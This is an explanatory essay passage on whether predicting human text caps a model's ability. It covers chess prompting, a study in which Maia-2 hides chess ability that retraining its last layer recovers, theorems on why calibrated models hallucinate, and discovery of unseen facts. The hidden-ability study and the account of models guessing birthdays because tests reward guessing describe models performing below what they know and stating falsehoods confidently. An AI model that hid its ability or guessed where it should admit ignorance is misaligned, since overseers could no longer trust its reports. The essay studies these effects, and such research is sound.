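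Generalization matters most for the claim that learning from people's text puts no ceiling on a model's ability. If one expert knows where a person was born and another knows which river runs through that town, a network trained on text from both could name the river near the person's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues argue that a network will do this if it favours simple solutions and if storing the separate facts and combining them is simpler than memorising every combination. Whether a network favours simple solutions depends on how it learns, and the log loss doesn't guarantee it.

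Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, suggested getting better chess from a predictor by changing the prompt. Many texts give the outcome before the events, so a list of moves might follow the words "a game which White wins". The ideal predictor would then favour moves that lead to White winning. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the usual probability of a move by

$$\frac{P(\text{White wins} \mid \text{move})}{P(\text{White wins})}$$

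Suppose 10% of chess players in some position choose a strong move and win 80% of the time, while the rest choose an ordinary move and win 50%. If the prompt says that the player won, an ideal predictor raises the probability of the strong move from 10% to about 15%. In a position where White usually wins half the time, a prompt saying that White won can at most double the probability of any move, and a move that people never make stays at zero. The effect repeats at every turn, so it may add up to much stronger play, but it is hard to see how it would reach the level of the chess engine Stockfish.

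Training a model to imitate strong players isn't enough to make it strong either. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a newer chess transformer that can be adapted to individual players. The base version had a rating of 1886. Fine-tuning it on the games of stars, including Hikaru Nakamura and Wesley So, improved its predictions of their moves for 13 of 14 players, by at most 3.2 percentage points, but the fine-tuned versions' ratings stayed within 40 points of the base version's. These networks play far below the ceiling set by their training data, so that ceiling doesn't explain their level.

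### Ability that the output hides

A predictor of weak players has to reproduce their mistakes, so its play may understate what it could do. The chess model Maia-2 is a small counterpart to Yudkowsky's actress, who plays a character's errors without being prone to them. Maia-2 is a transformer trained to predict human players' moves from the position and the players' ratings. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) varied only the rating and examined more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered when the rating was low and found the best move when it was high.

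They first checked whether the network represents less about the board when it predicts a weak player's moves. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the player's rating. They then retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move and holds 8.2% of the parameters. For the weakest ratings, the network then chose the best move in 82.8% of new positions, up from 14.4%.

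| Rating given to the network | Best move, original | Best move, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% |

The new last layer is a single linear step, so it could use only information already present in the internal state, though it might have learned some chess itself. A version trained only on the states for the strongest players kept most of the improvement when the researchers applied it to the states for weaker players.

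Maia-2 had also trained on strong players' games, and the researchers chose positions that it could already solve at the highest rating. So the experiment shows that a predictor can represent more chess knowledge than it uses in its play, but not that it represents more than its best players know. The sceptics are right that better prediction of people's text makes a model's unprompted answers more like theirs. But the model may still have a better answer, since Jiao and colleagues recovered one with a small change.

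### Why a good predictor states falsehoods

A predictor can state falsehoods because it copies people's mistakes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) describes another cause, which would exist even if people never wrote anything false.

Kalai and Vempala use the example of a sentence about what a named woman had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because that is a good prediction, but a model that writes whole sentences of this kind will almost always describe a lunch that never took place. They call such facts arbitrary, because no rule would let a reader work them out. Systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, follow from rules that a network can learn.

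Their theorem is about calibrated models, meaning models for which the statements generated with a given probability make up, on average, the same share of real text. If a random document is taken out of the training set, the chance that no other document states the same fact equals the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents. The next document written has about the same chance of containing a fact that is missing from the training set, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. A calibrated model therefore has to give about that much probability to statements it has not seen. If it can't tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

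With at least 99% probability over the choice of training set, and if unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true, the simplest version of the bound is

$$\text{false statements} \;\ge\; \text{facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; 300\,\frac{\text{true statements}}{\text{false statements}} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first term on the right is a share of the $n$ training documents, and the fraction is the number of possible true statements divided by the number of possible false ones. Suppose that a million documents each describe a lunch, that half of them describe a lunch that appears in no other document, and that possible false lunches outnumber true ones by a million to one. A perfectly calibrated model then invents at least 49% of the lunches it describes. The formula is of little use for birthdays, because there are only 364 wrong dates for every right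 one, which makes the third term 0.82.

In the sequel, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) close this gap by comparing writing a true statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is true. They prove that a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge an even mix of true statements and random false ones. If the training text never mentions a person, a judge can only guess whether a birthday given for that person is right and is wrong half the time, so a model that states the birthday should be wrong nearly always. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, the researchers expect a model with only its initial training to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

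Log loss explains why the model gives an answer instead of "I don't know". If texts always give a date, a predictor does best on an unknown birthday by giving each of 365 days an equal probability, for a loss of 8.5 bits. Moving half of its probability to "I don't know" would add another bit. But when the same model writes text, a date drawn from those probabilities is wrong 99.7% of the time.

Neither theorem implies that an ideal predictor would invent birthdays. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that exactly matched the true distribution of error-free text would make no errors, but learning that distribution would take a prohibitive amount of data. Invented birthdays therefore come from the gap between a trained model and the ideal one, which shrinks with more data. The ideal predictor would still repeat popular misconceptions as often as people do, because they are part of the distribution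 it predicts. The first theorem can't account for this second kind of error because, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, its framework counts any statement the source of documents can produce as a "fact" and has no separate notion of truth.

Developers can reduce false statements with further training, though Kalai and Vempala note that GPT-4 became less calibrated in the process. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors largely to tests that award points only for right answers, so that guessing a birthday scores better on average than saying "I don't know". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

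### True statements that nobody has written

To exceed the people who wrote its training text, a model would have to produce true statements that the text doesn't contain. Under the assumptions of Kalai and Vempala's theorem, this is practically impossible, because every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and almost all of them are false. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, instead assume that existing text makes some unseen statements plausible without settling whether they are true. For example, a chemist may have good reason to expect that an untested compound will work. They call these plausible statements the frontier.

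If the statements a model draws from the frontier have an average chance $\gamma$ of being true, it produces $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ discoveries for each falsehood. At 50%, it makes one discovery per falsehood, and at 10%, one per nine falsehoods. A model can improve this ratio by staying closer to what people already know. Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model's expected rate of discovery can't be much higher than the share of facts that appear once in training, which is the same share that forces a calibrated model to invent facts such as what someone ate for lunch.

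They tested this by training open models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA with specified effects. A proposal counted only if it exactly matched a result published after the models' training data ended. In both fields and both families of models, the models made more discoveries when their training sets had more facts that appeared only once. The test shows that models can find results missing from their training text, but people had already found all of these results by the time of the test, so it leaves open whether models can find results that people haven't.

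The strongest systems of 2026 seem to have surpassed, in some areas, the people whose text they learned from. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that, during their work, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials, and to a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. These cases don't settle what prediction alone can achieve, because developers also train such models by reinforcement learning on checkable results. That training rewards a correct proof even if no person would have written it, whereas the log loss on human text doesn't.
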